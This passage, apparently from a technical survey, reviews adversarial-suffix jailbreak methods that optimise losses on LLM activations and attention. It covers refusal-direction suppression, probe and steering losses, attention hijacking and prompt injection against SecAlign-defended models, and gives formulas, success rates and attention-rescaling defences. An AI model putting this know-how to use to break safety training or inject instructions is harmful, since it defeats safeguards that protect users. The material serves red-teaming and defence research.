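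In the last row, where the activations were edited directly, only half of the answers were harmful, so a suffix that reproduced the edit perfectly would probably do no better. The actual suffixes reached about half that rate. Some of this shortfall comes from the search, because doubling the steps to 500 raised the HarmBench rate from 27.3% to 31.8% on Gemma and from 40.9% to 54.5% on Qwen3 1.7B. Ordinary GCG had reached 50.0% on Qwen with 250 steps, so the internal loss had no clear advantage there.

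The same thesis used the third loss to make models answer in German. On Gemma, this worked for 86.7% of 30 requests, compared with 36.7% for GCG with a German target phrase. An internal loss alone can therefore be enough for some behaviours. The loss fell about as far for refusal as for German, so the thesis suggests that the refusal vector may have more to do with avoiding refusal phrases than with giving harmful answers. German is also an easier goal, because any coherent answer in German counts, while a harmful answer has to contain what the user asked for.

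### One site or the whole network

Cakar and colleagues report in their abstract that suppressing refusal everywhere worked better than suppressing it at one layer and position, which they take to suggest that refusal is distributed across the network. In an earlier abstract of the work, *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, written for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, they reported instead that suppression at one site worked better and concluded that refusal is "causally localized". The two abstracts are otherwise almost identical.

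The course paper has a table that fits the earlier claim. These are the success rates for the two losses in each version:

| Judge | Single, 2025 | All, 2025 | Single, 2026 | All, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 82% | 75% | 84% | 91% |
| Llama Guard | 4% | 0% | 6% | 9% |
| HarmBench | 6% | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The order reversed for phrase matching and Llama Guard, but Single ranked first on HarmBench both times. The later experiment used different training prompts and different refusal directions, since Kehe and colleagues had given Token and All a separate direction for each layer. Either change could have helped All, even with no difference in where the model represents refusal.

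Chance could also have produced the reversal. Each rate comes from a single suffix, and Huang and colleagues found that GCG's results vary considerably between random seeds. Testing one suffix on many requests gives a precise estimate for that suffix, but little information about what the same loss would produce on another run. On HarmBench, the 2026 gap between Single and All would amount to three answers in a test set of 100.

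The other losses don't fit either account well. If refusal were spread over the network, covering more layers or more positions should help, but by phrase matching, Layer (81%) and Token (76%) both did worse than Single (84%). Only All, which covers everything at once, did better than Single, which is hard to explain if refusal sits at one site.

Even a reliable difference between the losses would not show where refusal is located, because a loss can work better simply by being easier to optimise. Cakar and colleagues say in the body of the paper, but not in the abstract, that the broader loss may just give the search a richer gradient. Success with Single would be equally ambiguous, because a suffix that lowers the projection at one site also changes activations at many others.

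Locating where refusal depends on the direction requires editing the activations at one site at a time, whereas the ablation in these experiments acts at every layer and position. The steering edit on Gemma was narrower. It changed only the template tokens, in four of the 26 layers, and half of the answers became harmful. Much of that model's refusal must therefore pass through those tokens, though the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the four layers.

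### The separate results on Gemma 3

The paper also introduces a search method called Soft-GCG. It gives each suffix position a set of weights over the vocabulary, adjusts the weights by gradient descent, and then picks the token with the highest weight, whereas GCG swaps whole tokens. Cakar and colleagues report that Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 minutes for GCG. Soft-GCG minimises the ordinary output loss, so its results are not evidence about the five internal losses.

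Soft-GCG's success rate on Google's Gemma 3 models fell from 100% at 270 million parameters to 57.7% at 1 billion, 33.6% at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion. These rates come from phrase matching alone, and the smallest model had become incoherent, so its 100% can't mean that it gave harmful answers to every request. Cakar and colleagues state in their abstract that larger models also resisted attacks on activations, but they ran the internal losses only on Llama 2 7B and so did not test that claim directly.

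## Matching the activations of accepted prompts

A loss that suppresses the refusal direction constrains only one component of an activation, so the result may not resemble the activation of any prompt that the model answers. Other attacks search for a prompt whose activations resemble those of accepted prompts. The attacker can measure this resemblance by how far the activations move in a chosen direction, whether they cross a boundary, or how closely they match a particular vector.

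### Directions, boundaries and points

In the earlier two-number example, harmful prompts averaged $(5,2)$, harmless prompts averaged $(1,-1)$, and the refusal direction was $\hat r = (0.8, 0.6)$. Suppose a harmful request starts at $(7,-1)$ and three suffixes move it to different places. The table gives three losses for each suffix. The direction loss is the projection onto $\hat r$. The boundary loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a linear classifier assigns to "harmless", where the classifier's boundary lies halfway between the two averages. The point loss is the squared distance from the harmless average.

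| Suffix | Final activation | Direction loss | Boundary loss | Point loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0 |
| B | (−5, −5) | −7 | 0.00006 | 52 |
| C | (7, −9) | 0.2 | 0.08 | 100 |

All three suffixes move the request out of the refusal region, since the classifier now labels it harmless, but only A moves it to where accepted prompts lie. The direction loss is lowest for B, and would be lower still for a suffix that went further. The boundary loss is also lowest for B, but by so little that a search gains almost nothing by continuing after it has crossed the boundary. Neither loss separates A from C, which has moved a long way sideways. The point loss does, but it is much harder to minimise because it sets a target for every number in the activation instead of for one combination of them.

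### The acceptance direction

Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, built a direction loss from 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions with similar wording. One harmless question asks how to capture precious moments with a camera, for example, and its harmful counterpart asks how to capture a person. The similar wording is meant to leave harmfulness as the main difference between the two sets. They recorded the last input token's activation after the last layer and reduced it to two numbers by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most:

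$$g(h) = W^{\top}(h - \mu)$$

The two columns of $W$ are those directions, and $\mu$ is the mean activation. Let $c_a$ be the centre of the reduced harmless activations and $c_r$ the centre of the harmful ones. The acceptance direction and the loss of a prompt $x$ are then

$$e_a = \frac{c_a - c_r}{\lVert c_a - c_r \rVert}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{acc}}(x) = -\big[g(h(x)) - g(h(x_0))\big]^{\top} e_a$$

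where $x_0$ is the prompt before the attack. The bracket is the prompt's movement within the two-dimensional plane, and the product with $e_a$ keeps the part of it that points from the refusal centre towards the acceptance centre. On Llama 2 7B, the plane retained 50% of the total variance, and 86% of that was the difference between the two groups.

Since $g$ is linear apart from a constant, the loss depends on the original activation only through its projection onto the vector $We_a$. This vector is the refusal direction for the same prompts, reversed and projected onto the plane. The acceptance loss is therefore very similar to the Negative loss of Cakar and colleagues, and like that loss it keeps rewarding movement after the activation has passed the harmless average.

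Lin and colleagues put the new loss in place of the output loss in GCG and AutoDAN, and attacked all 520 AdvBench requests one at a time. The HarmBench classifier gave these success rates:

| Model | GCG | GCG, acceptance loss | AutoDAN | AutoDAN, acceptance loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40.96% | 69.42% | 13.08% | 15.00% |
| Llama 2 13B | 26.15% | 62.31% | 5.19% | 4.81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.12% | 73.85% | 1.92% | 8.65% |
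| Vicuna 7B | 99.62% | 98.85% | 99.42% | 99.42% |
| Gemma 7B | 62.31% | 80.77% | 59.81% | 46.15% |

With GCG, the acceptance loss more than doubled the success rate on Llama 2 13B and raised it on every other model except Vicuna, where it could not go any higher. It used at most 300 steps per request, compared with 500 for the output loss. AutoDAN benefited much less. Its search relies mostly on random changes, and the loss fluctuated instead of falling steadily.

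These rates are far above the 3% that Cakar and colleagues got from the Negative loss on Llama 2 7B. The two losses are very similar, so most of the gap probably comes from the rest of the set-up. Lin and colleagues made a new suffix for each request, checked the model's answer at every step, and stopped as soon as the HarmBench classifier counted it as a success. A request therefore counted as broken if any suffix along the way worked, which amounts to best-of-N scoring with hundreds of attempts. On 100 requests to Llama 3, ordinary GCG succeeded 60% of the time with this stopping rule and 10% without it. The rule applied to both GCG's loss and the internal loss, so it doesn't bias the comparison towards the internal one. But the internal loss's success rates also depend on the classifier, which chose among the suffixes by judging the model's output.

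The positions of the prompts in the plane also suggest that moving a prompt along the acceptance direction isn't enough for an attack to succeed. Plain requests to Llama 2 7B started 85.0 units from the acceptance centre, measured along that direction. With ordinary GCG, failed prompts ended at an average of 72.6 units and successful ones at 45.5. This pattern gave Lin and colleagues the idea for the loss. With the new loss, successful prompts averaged 24.8 units and failed ones 32.6, so the failed prompts ended closer to the centre, on average, than the successful prompts from ordinary GCG.

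Gemma 7B fits the explanation least well. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts made up only 8% of the variance in its activations, and successful attacks didn't consistently lie further along the acceptance direction than failed ones. Fewer than 5% of plain harmful requests succeeded on Gemma, so it must distinguish the two groups somewhere, although Lin and colleagues conclude that it can't. Two groups that differ in one direction and vary widely in many others can be easy to separate, even though the difference between them makes up little of the total variance. That could be why the acceptance loss still raised GCG's success rate on Gemma by 18 points, but nobody has tested this.

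### Off-topic answers

The easiest way to make a harmful request's activation resemble that of an accepted prompt is to change the request into a harmless one. Lin and colleagues describe a suffix instructing the model to forget the question and tell a joke. The model tells a joke, and the activation from which it started really was that of an acceptable prompt. In another case, a request about injuring people produced tips on improving one's estimation skills. Both attacks failed even though the loss was low.

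Lin and colleagues attribute these answers to over-optimisation. The acceptance loss has no term for the meaning of the request, and it rewards movement without limit. After the model has stopped refusing, further steps can still lower the loss by pulling the prompt away from its original subject. Stopping at the first harmful answer limits this drift. The standard output loss is partly protected against it because its target phrase repeats the request.

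### Probes and steering targets

Steering activations away from refusal had failed to produce a working attack in Winninger's 2024 course project. A later attack, Subspace Rerouting, did much better by training classifiers to define its target region. Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025) described it in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*. They collected 60 harmful requests from AdvBench and changed a few words in each to make a harmless version. They then trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish the harmful requests from the harmless ones using the last token's activation. On Llama 3.2 1B, the probes were at least 95% accurate from the third of 16 layers onwards.

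The attack uses the probes at a few chosen layers $\ell_k$. If $p_k(h) = \sigma(w_k \cdot h + b_k)$ is the probability that an activation comes from a harmful prompt, with $\sigma$ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the probe loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} = -\sum_{k} \alpha_k \log\big(1 - p_k(h^{(\ell_k)})\big)$$

with a weight $\alpha_k$ for each layer. (The paper describes $p_k$ as the probability of the harmless class, but the formula would then push activations the wrong way.) The model doesn't have to produce any output for this, so each pass can stop at the last layer that has a probe.

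The steering loss uses refusal directions instead of probes. Let $h_k^*$ be the activation of the request before the attack, $h_k$ the current one, and $P_\perp$ the operation that removes the component along $\hat r_k$. With $a_k$ for the steering strength, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{steer}} = \sum_k \alpha_k \big((1+a_k)\,\hat r_k \cdot h_k^* - \hat r_k \cdot h_k\big)^2 + \sum_k \beta_k \big\lVert P_\perp h_k^* - P_\perp h_k \big\rVert^2$$

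At $a_k = -1$, the first term is the squared projection from the IRIS loss. At $a_k = -3$, a request that starts with a projection of 5 has a target projection of −10. The second term penalizes changes to the rest of the activation. With equal weights, the two terms add up to the squared distance from a single steered activation, so this is a point loss. Winninger and colleagues found that the second term contributed very little in practice, so the attack mostly set a value for the projection.

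A probe and a refusal direction can define nearly the same boundary. The probe's boundary is the flat surface $w \cdot h + b = 0$, which is at right angles to $w$. Classifying prompts as harmful or harmless by the sign of $\hat r \cdot h$ gives the boundary $\hat r \cdot h = 0$. The two boundaries coincide when $w$ and $\hat r$ point the same way and $b$ is zero. The first condition is plausible because, for two groups with the same spread in every direction, the best linear classifier has $w$ parallel to the difference in means. Winninger and colleagues found that their probes roughly met both conditions.

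Even so, the two losses gave very different success rates. The table compares them with nanoGCG, an improved version of GCG that uses an output loss:

| Model | Probe loss | Steering loss | nanoGCG | No suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 91% | 95% | 85% | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88% | 53% | 6% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 84% | 54% | 53% | 0% |

The 80% to 95% success rate in the abstract uses the better loss for each model. The 95% comes from Qwen, which is a weak test because nanoGCG did nearly as well there. The advantage over nanoGCG is clearest on the two Llama models. On Gemma, the 53% for nanoGCG matches its best-of-ten rate, and a single attempt succeeded only 20% of the time. The probe loss was also much faster, producing a jailbreak in between a few seconds and four minutes, while one nanoGCG attempt took from 35 minutes to about two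 hours.

Winninger and colleagues couldn't explain why the steering loss did worse and suspect that they chose its form badly. One possible reason is that the probe loss is almost zero at any layer where the activation has crossed the boundary, so the search can focus on the layers where it hasn't. The steering loss still penalises a suffix whose activations have crossed at every layer if their projections fall short of their distant targets.

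Other researchers have not reproduced the high rates. Winninger and colleagues had measured success with a phrase filter, a language model as judge and manual checks of unclear cases. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a thesis, re-scored outputs from Subspace Rerouting with a different judge and found substantially lower success rates. The thesis also ran the steering loss on Gemma 2 2B, in the cosine form that the published code uses, and most of the answers were not harmful (see the two cosine rows in the earlier table).

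Some of the failures Winninger and colleagues saw came from the data used to train the probes. About 46% of AdvBench concerns cybersecurity, so the probes and refusal directions partly reflected programming instead of harm. Many suffixes made a model discuss bombs but end up writing a Python class named "Bomb". When the added text was long or came before the request, Llama answered nearly every question about bombs with a recipe for a cake described as an explosion of flavour. The recipe is off topic in the same way as the joke, and a better dataset would only partly prevent such answers.

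The probe loss also ranked suffixes imperfectly. In a run on one request to Llama 3.2 1B, 92 of 160 candidate suffixes worked. The suffix with the lowest loss, 0.076, failed, while the most harmful answer came from a suffix with a loss of 0.11.

When the loss included only a probe about a third of the way through the same model, the search crossed the probe's boundary every time, but every attack failed because later layers moved the activation back. Adding a second probe near the end raised the success rate to 54%, and adding a third between them raised it to 100%. This is further evidence that a model can still refuse when an activation satisfies the loss at one layer.

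Suffixes from both attacks transferred poorly. Those that Winninger and colleagues made on one small model succeeded on at most 33% of requests to another, and usually on few or none. Those that Lin and colleagues made on Llama 2 7B succeeded on 24% of requests to GPT-3.5, compared with 30% for ordinary GCG, and on 1% to GPT-4. IRIS suffixes did much better on commercial models, but Huang and colleagues picked the best of 50 suffixes, while Lin and colleagues used each suffix only on the request it was made for. Paraphrasing the prompts also undid most attacks. It reduced the success rate of the acceptance loss on Llama 2 7B from 75% to 5%, and the activations moved mainly within the two-dimensional plane. The suffixes' effect therefore seems to depend on their exact tokens.

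### Keeping the request recognisable

Some attacks combine a classifier with a term that is supposed to limit side effects. One is SCAV, which Huang and colleagues used as a baseline for IRIS. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, train a linear classifier on activations from 140 malicious and 140 safe instructions. If $P_m(h)$ is the resulting probability that an activation is malicious, the loss of an attack prompt $s$ is

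$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SCAV}}(s) = P_m\big(h(q \oplus s)\big)\,\big\lVert h(q \oplus s) - h(q) \big\rVert$$

with both activations taken from the last layer. The second factor is meant to prevent large shifts that would make the answer incoherent. AutoDAN's genetic search minimises the product.

Because the loss multiplies the two factors, it is zero if the activation doesn't move at all, even though the model still refuses. Suppose one prompt moves the activation by 1 unit and leaves the probability at 0.99, while another moves it by 50 units and cuts the probability to 0.03. Their losses are 0.99 and 1.5, so the search would keep the useless prompt. This may matter little in practice, because AutoDAN's long handwritten starting prompts already move the activation a good distance.

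On Llama 2 7B, SCAV's prompts got useful answers to 44% of 50 AdvBench requests, compared with 14% for AutoDAN and 10% for GCG. The gain over AutoDAN is more informative because both attacks use the same search. About half of SCAV's answers still contained repetition, inconsistencies or other language flaws, so the distance factor didn't keep them coherent. SCAV also transferred better than the two attacks on small models and Llama 2 described above. Prompts made on Llama 2 7B got useful answers from GPT-4 for 52% of AdvBench requests, but for only 20% of requests in a second test set.

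Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionAttacker*, try to preserve the meaning of the request instead of limiting the movement of its activation. They rewrite the whole request with a diffusion language model, which starts from random noise and refines all the words together over many steps. Unlike a suffix, a rewrite can also change the activations at the request's own tokens. With $g$ again for reduction by principal components and $\bar e(x)$ for the average embedding of a text's tokens, the loss of a rewritten request $x'$ is

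$$\mathcal{L}(x') = -\lambda \log\big(1 - \sigma(w^{\top} g(h(x')) + b)\big) + 1 - \cos\big(\bar e(x'), \bar e(x)\big)$$

The first term is a boundary loss, in which $w$ and $b$ come from a classifier that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The rest penalises a rewrite whose words differ too much from those of the original request $x$.

An ablation kept the diffusion model but replaced the boundary loss with the usual "Sure, here is" target. On Llama 3, the success rate fell from 74% to 64%, as judged by GPT-4o, which counted only harmful answers that matched the request. On three other models, it fell by 8 to 13 points. GCG reached 54% on Llama 3, so the new way of generating prompts seems to have helped about as much as the new loss.

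Wang and colleagues didn't test the attack without the similarity term, so its contribution is unknown. Averaging token embeddings is a crude measure of meaning, because a request that kept its nouns but asked for a Python class would still score as similar.

### Imitating a steering vector

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a thesis dated August 2026, uses a point loss with a separate target for each request. It first runs the model on the request with a steering vector added at the template tokens and records the resulting activations $t_p^{(\ell)}$. GCG then searches for a suffix that produces the same activations with no steering:

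$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{p}\big\lVert h_p^{(\ell)}(q \oplus s) - t_p^{(\ell)}\big\rVert^2$$

The sum covers four layers and all the template tokens. These tokens come after the suffix, so the suffix can affect every activation in the loss.

On Gemma 2 2B, adding the German vector directly produced German answers to 90.0% of the requests, and the suffixes did almost as well, at 86.7%. The refusal vector made only half of the answers harmful, and its suffixes reproduced about half of that effect, as the earlier table for this model shows.

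The two behaviours probably also differ in how easily ordinary language can produce them. Anyone can get a German answer by asking for one, so readable text can come close to the German target, but no equally simple sentence makes a safety-trained model help with a harmful request. Attempts to rewrite universal suffixes as readable text fit this explanation. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the German suffix halfway through the search, the success rate on new requests rose from 73.3% to 96.7%, and the finished suffix worked on every request to the larger Gemma 2 9B. For refusal, rewriting generally made the suffixes worse.

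The thesis also tested whether the restriction to real tokens was the obstacle by replacing the 20 suffix tokens with 20 freely adjustable embeddings. With the German vector at half strength on Gemma, this embedding-space attack succeeded 96.7% of the time, compared with 53.3% for real tokens. Some input could therefore reach the target activations, and the restriction to real tokens accounted for most of the shortfall. Rounding each embedding to the nearest token gave no German answers. The thesis didn't run this test for refusal, so it's unclear whether the restriction also explains the gap there.

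The average change in activations that the German suffixes caused was also used as a steering vector, and adding it produced German answers to 80% of requests. The suffixes therefore seem to work by moving activations as intended, rather than through a side effect that the loss doesn't measure.

### Whether real prompts can reach the target

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered activation almost certainly cannot match the activation of any prompt exactly. A model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so there are finitely many prompts, and each produces one activation at a given layer and position. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and a steered activation would have to land exactly on one of them.

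In their proof, Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between a steered activation and an unsteered one as a function of the model's weights. Under the paper's assumptions, this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. They find weights for which the distance is not zero, so the second case applies. The probability of a match is therefore zero for randomly initialised weights, and they argue that it remains zero after ordinary training. The result also holds for difference-in-means vectors, which depend on the weights.

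However, an attacker doesn't need an exact match. The theorem means that a point loss won't reach zero, but it doesn't set a minimum distance, and Mishra and colleagues leave that question for future work. The theorem has even less bearing on a boundary loss, which accepts any activation on the harmless side. There are far fewer suffixes than possible activations. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{102}$ suffixes of 20 tokens, while an activation of 4,096 numbers has about $10^{1233}$ possible patterns even if each number can only be high or low. The suffixes therefore can't come near most vectors, but a boundary is a much easier target because many suffixes may fall on one side of a flat surface.

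Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Their algorithm tries every token at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations. With steered activations, it failed at the first token every time, and the nearest tokens mostly reproduced the original request, which the model refused as usual. This is a much stricter test than an attack has to pass, because the steering applied to every position, including the first, where the activation depends on a single token. An attack's suffix has to match only the activations that come after it.

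In another experiment, up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests came before a new one. With more examples, the model refused less often, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. A prompt can therefore jailbreak a model without bringing its activations closer to the steered ones, and an attack that minimises the distance to a steered activation would miss such prompts.

Winninger and colleagues compared suffixes with direct edits to the activations of Llama 3.2 1B. The edited activations crossed to the acceptance side but drifted back in the following layers, and their distribution stayed different from that of ordinary prompts. With suffixes from the steering loss, the activations remained on the acceptance side even at layers the loss didn't include, and their distribution was about as close to that of ordinary prompts as with random suffixes. Real prompts can therefore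 reach the acceptance region without reproducing the edited activations. The comparison included only successful suffixes, so it doesn't show how often a search succeeds.

The results for SCAV give a rough idea of how much weaker an attack is when it has to use prompts. When Xu and colleagues used their classifiers to edit the activations of Llama 2 7B directly, the model gave useful answers to 92% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 44% when they used prompts. At most part of this gap is due to activations that prompts can't produce, because the edits covered many layers while the loss used to find the prompts covered only the last, and a longer search might have found better prompts.

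## Losses on attention patterns

The internal losses described so far act on activations, which already contain the information attention has gathered from earlier tokens. A few attacks target attention directly. Their losses reward a suffix for taking up much of the attention at the end of the prompt, which leaves less for the harmful request.

### How a suffix can crowd out a request

An attention head at position $n$ compares its query vector $q_n$ with the key vector $k_i$ of every token up to that point. The softmax function turns the results into weights:

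$$A_{n,i} = \frac{\exp\big(q_n \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k}\big)}{\sum_{j \le n} \exp\big(q_n \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\big)}$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The weights add up to 1, so tokens compete for them. Suppose the exponentials for the request's tokens total 6 and those for the rest of the prompt total 2. The request then gets 75% of the attention. A suffix whose exponentials total 12 cuts this to 30%, although the request itself hasn't changed.

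The suffix can't alter the request's keys, so it lowers the request's share of attention mainly by adding keys that match the query better, or by changing the queries of the template tokens that follow the suffix.

*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) measures the ratio of the attention a request receives during an attack to the attention it receives alone, on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio across all heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of a GCG run to 0.3 after 2,000 steps. It presumably started below 1 because any added text takes some of the attention.

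They also replaced random parts of finished attack prompts with a placeholder. The more of the attack text they left intact, the less attention the request received and the more often the attack succeeded. The same happened with AutoDAN and with many-shot jailbreaking, which puts examples of answered harmful requests before the new one. But the amount of remaining attack text affects both attention and success, so the experiment doesn't show that one causes the other.

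### An early attention loss

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *AttnGCG*, had already added an attention term to GCG's output loss. With $S$ for the suffix positions, $O$ for the positions of the target phrase and $A$ for the attention weights in the last layer, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AttnGCG}}(s) = w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(s) \;-\; \frac{w_a}{|O|\,|S|}\sum_{j \in O}\sum_{i \in S} A_{j,i}$$

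where $w_t$ and $w_a$ set the balance between the terms. The average success rate over seven models rose from 64.3% to 70.6%, as judged by GPT-4. The gains on individual models ranged from 1 to 12 percentage points. With 100 requests per model, the smaller ones could easily be due to chance, but all seven went in the same direction.

The term helped more with universal suffixes. Wang and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others. Adding the term raised the average success rate from 80.3% to 91.7%, and the rate on Llama 3 8B from 55% to 79%. Transfer to commercial models hardly improved. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the success rate was 0.5% without the term and 1% with it.

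Reducing attention to the request doesn't always make an attack more successful. Llama 2 7B attended much less to the request with AutoDAN's prompts than with AttnGCG's suffixes, but AutoDAN succeeded on 35% of requests, compared with 58% for AttnGCG. Wang and colleagues explain that a model can produce irrelevant text when it attends too little to the request, and they rely on the output term to prevent this.

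### Tracing the attack to the template tokens

The AttnGCG loss counts attention from the tokens of the answer. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif found that the critical step comes slightly earlier, at the template tokens. They made about 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each optimised on a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests. They define a suffix's universality as the share of requests on which it works. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest on 20% to 60%.

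To find where the suffixes take effect, they took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix, in every layer. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked the template tokens, but attacks failed only occasionally when they blocked the opening words of the answer.

The model predicts the first word of its answer at the last template token, so the block might have worked only by stopping the answer from starting with "Sure". To check this, the researchers repeated the test with an agreeable opening already written into the answer. For most suffixes, the block still made over 60% of the attacks fail.

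They also tried to make failed attacks succeed. They took 300 pairs of prompts with the same request, where one prompt succeeded and the other failed, and copied what the attention heads had added at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Copying the first few tokens of the answer as well helped slightly more.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that the suffix works through the template tokens. They are less informative about whether the amount of attention matters, because blocking attention to the suffix removes its content as well as its share of the attention, and the copied vectors reflect both. Working through the template tokens may also explain how the answer stays on topic, since each new token of the answer can still attend to the request.

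### Dominance and universality

Attention weights alone don't show how much a token contributes, since a head can give a large weight to a token and copy very little from it. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore measure the vectors that the heads add to the residual stream. If $W^{(\ell,k)}$ is the matrix that determines what head $k$ in layer $\ell$ copies, the contribution of token $i$ to the last template token $n$ is, apart from normalisation,

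$$c_i^{(\ell)} = \sum_k A_{n,i}^{(\ell,k)}\, W^{(\ell,k)} h_i^{(\ell-1)}$$

With $c^{(\ell)}$ for the sum over all tokens, the dominance of a group of tokens $T$ is

$$D_T^{(\ell)} = \frac{\big(\sum_{i \in T} c_i^{(\ell)}\big) \cdot c^{(\ell)}}{\lVert c^{(\ell)} \rVert^2}$$

Suppose the suffix contributes $(3,1)$, the request contributes $(1,-1)$, and the other tokens contribute nothing. The total is $(4,0)$, so the suffix has a dominance of 12/16, or 0.75, and the request has 0.25. The scores of all groups always add up to 1.

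Researchers compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of added text, including random words, historical facts, style instructions and handwritten demands to begin with "Sure, here is". In the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of any other kind, and the request contributed very little, an effect the researchers call hijacking.

A suffix's average dominance over a set of requests also helps predict its universality. The rank correlation between the two was 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62, and 0.62 at layer 21 of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Dominance in Gemma's first and last layers showed no such correlation.

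High dominance could be a by-product of a successful attack, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only prompts that the model had refused. More universal suffixes still had higher dominance. The difference therefore exists before the model answers, and a single forward pass is enough to measure it. However, a correlation of 0.55 leaves most of the variation in universality unexplained.

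### The combined loss

Ben-Tov and colleagues then added a reward for attention to GCG's output loss. With $C$ for the template positions, the combined loss, written as a quantity to minimise, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hijack}}(s) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(s) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{\ell,\,k}\;\sum_{j \in C}\;\sum_{i \in S} A_{j,i}^{(\ell,k)}$$

The sum covers every head in all layers except the first few and last few. It uses plain attention weights as a stand-in for dominance and, unlike AttnGCG, measures attention from the template tokens.

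They ran GCG with and without the extra term on ten requests, one at a time, and repeated this with three random seeds. They also optimised one universal suffix on all ten requests together, which takes as much compute as ten single runs. The last two columns of the table give the share of single-request suffixes that were more universal than the suffix optimised on all ten.

| Model | Average universality, GCG | With attention term | Beat the ten-request suffix, GCG | With attention term |
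|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.2% | 20.9% | 0% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% | 9.5% | 37.5% | 63.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% | 33.6% | 45.7% |

The study's reported gain of up to five times comes from Llama 3.1, where the average rose by a factor of 4.5 from a very low base. Universality nearly doubled on Gemma 2, but the gain on Qwen 2.5 is within the margin of error. Each single-request run had the same budget with and without the loss term, so the comparison isolates its effect.

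The comparison with the ten-request suffix is less even, because an attacker has ten chances to beat it and must then test the suffixes to find the one that did. Ordinary GCG also beat the ten-request suffix fairly often on two of the models, so that suffix is not a strong baseline for the attention term there.

The researchers also kept the ordinary output loss but started the search from a handwritten jailbreak, and most of the gains were similar. The resulting suffixes had dominance between that of ordinary GCG and that of the combined loss. An attacker can therefore get much of the benefit without computing any internal quantity, as LeVi and colleagues also found when they started GCG from old suffixes.

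### Weakening the strongest links

If attacks depend on unusually strong attention to the suffix, reducing that attention should stop them. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this without retraining the models. They ranked all links from user-message tokens to template tokens by attention weight and cut the contributions of the top 1% to a tenth. The method doesn't require knowing which tokens belong to a suffix, so it can run on ordinary prompts too.

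For each model, the study used 1,500 attack prompts, chosen so that 60% succeeded. With the defence, the success rate fell to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on a test of knowledge and a test of helpfulness fell by about 1 to 2 percentage points. However, the attack suffixes were optimised on the undefended models. An attacker who knew about the defence could optimise suffixes with it switched on, and might find some that spread their influence over many weaker links.

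Hu and colleagues changed attention in nearly the opposite way. Their defence divides the scores by a number below 1 before the softmax, which increases the largest weights. On prompts that had all succeeded without the defence, the average success rate fell to 51%, while the models' win rate on a helpfulness test fell from 83.2% to 80.7%. They also ran GCG against the defended models and report that the defence remained effective, particularly on the models that were easiest to attack.

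One defence reduces the largest attention weights and the other increases them, yet both stop many attacks. Some of the benefit may therefore come from disrupting the exact attention pattern that an attack prompt depends on, whether or not the defence restores attention to the request.

### Attention in prompt injection

An attention loss has produced larger gains on a different problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes for someone else, such as a web page. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) attacked models fine-tuned with SecAlign, a defence that teaches them to ignore instructions in such text. The hidden instruction was to print "Hacked", so the attack did not have to overcome the models' refusal of harmful requests.

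Their loss rewards attention to the instruction itself, with $P$ for its positions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inject}} = \sum_{\ell,\,k} w^{(\ell,k)}\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in P} A_{n,i}^{(\ell,k)}\Big)$$

The weight $w^{(\ell,k)}$ reflects how strongly the probability of the target output responds to small changes in that head's attention. Pandya and colleagues drop the three-quarters of heads with the least effect. They minimise this loss for most of the run, then finish with the ordinary output loss.

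With 20 adjustable tokens, the attention-loss attack succeeded on 75% of 40 examples against a defended Mistral model, compared with 32.5% for GCG. On Llama 3, the success rates were 20% and 12.5%, a difference of only three examples, but with 25 tokens they were 57.5% and 32.5%. Both attacks used the same number of steps and forward passes, but the attention-loss attack took about twice as long to run.

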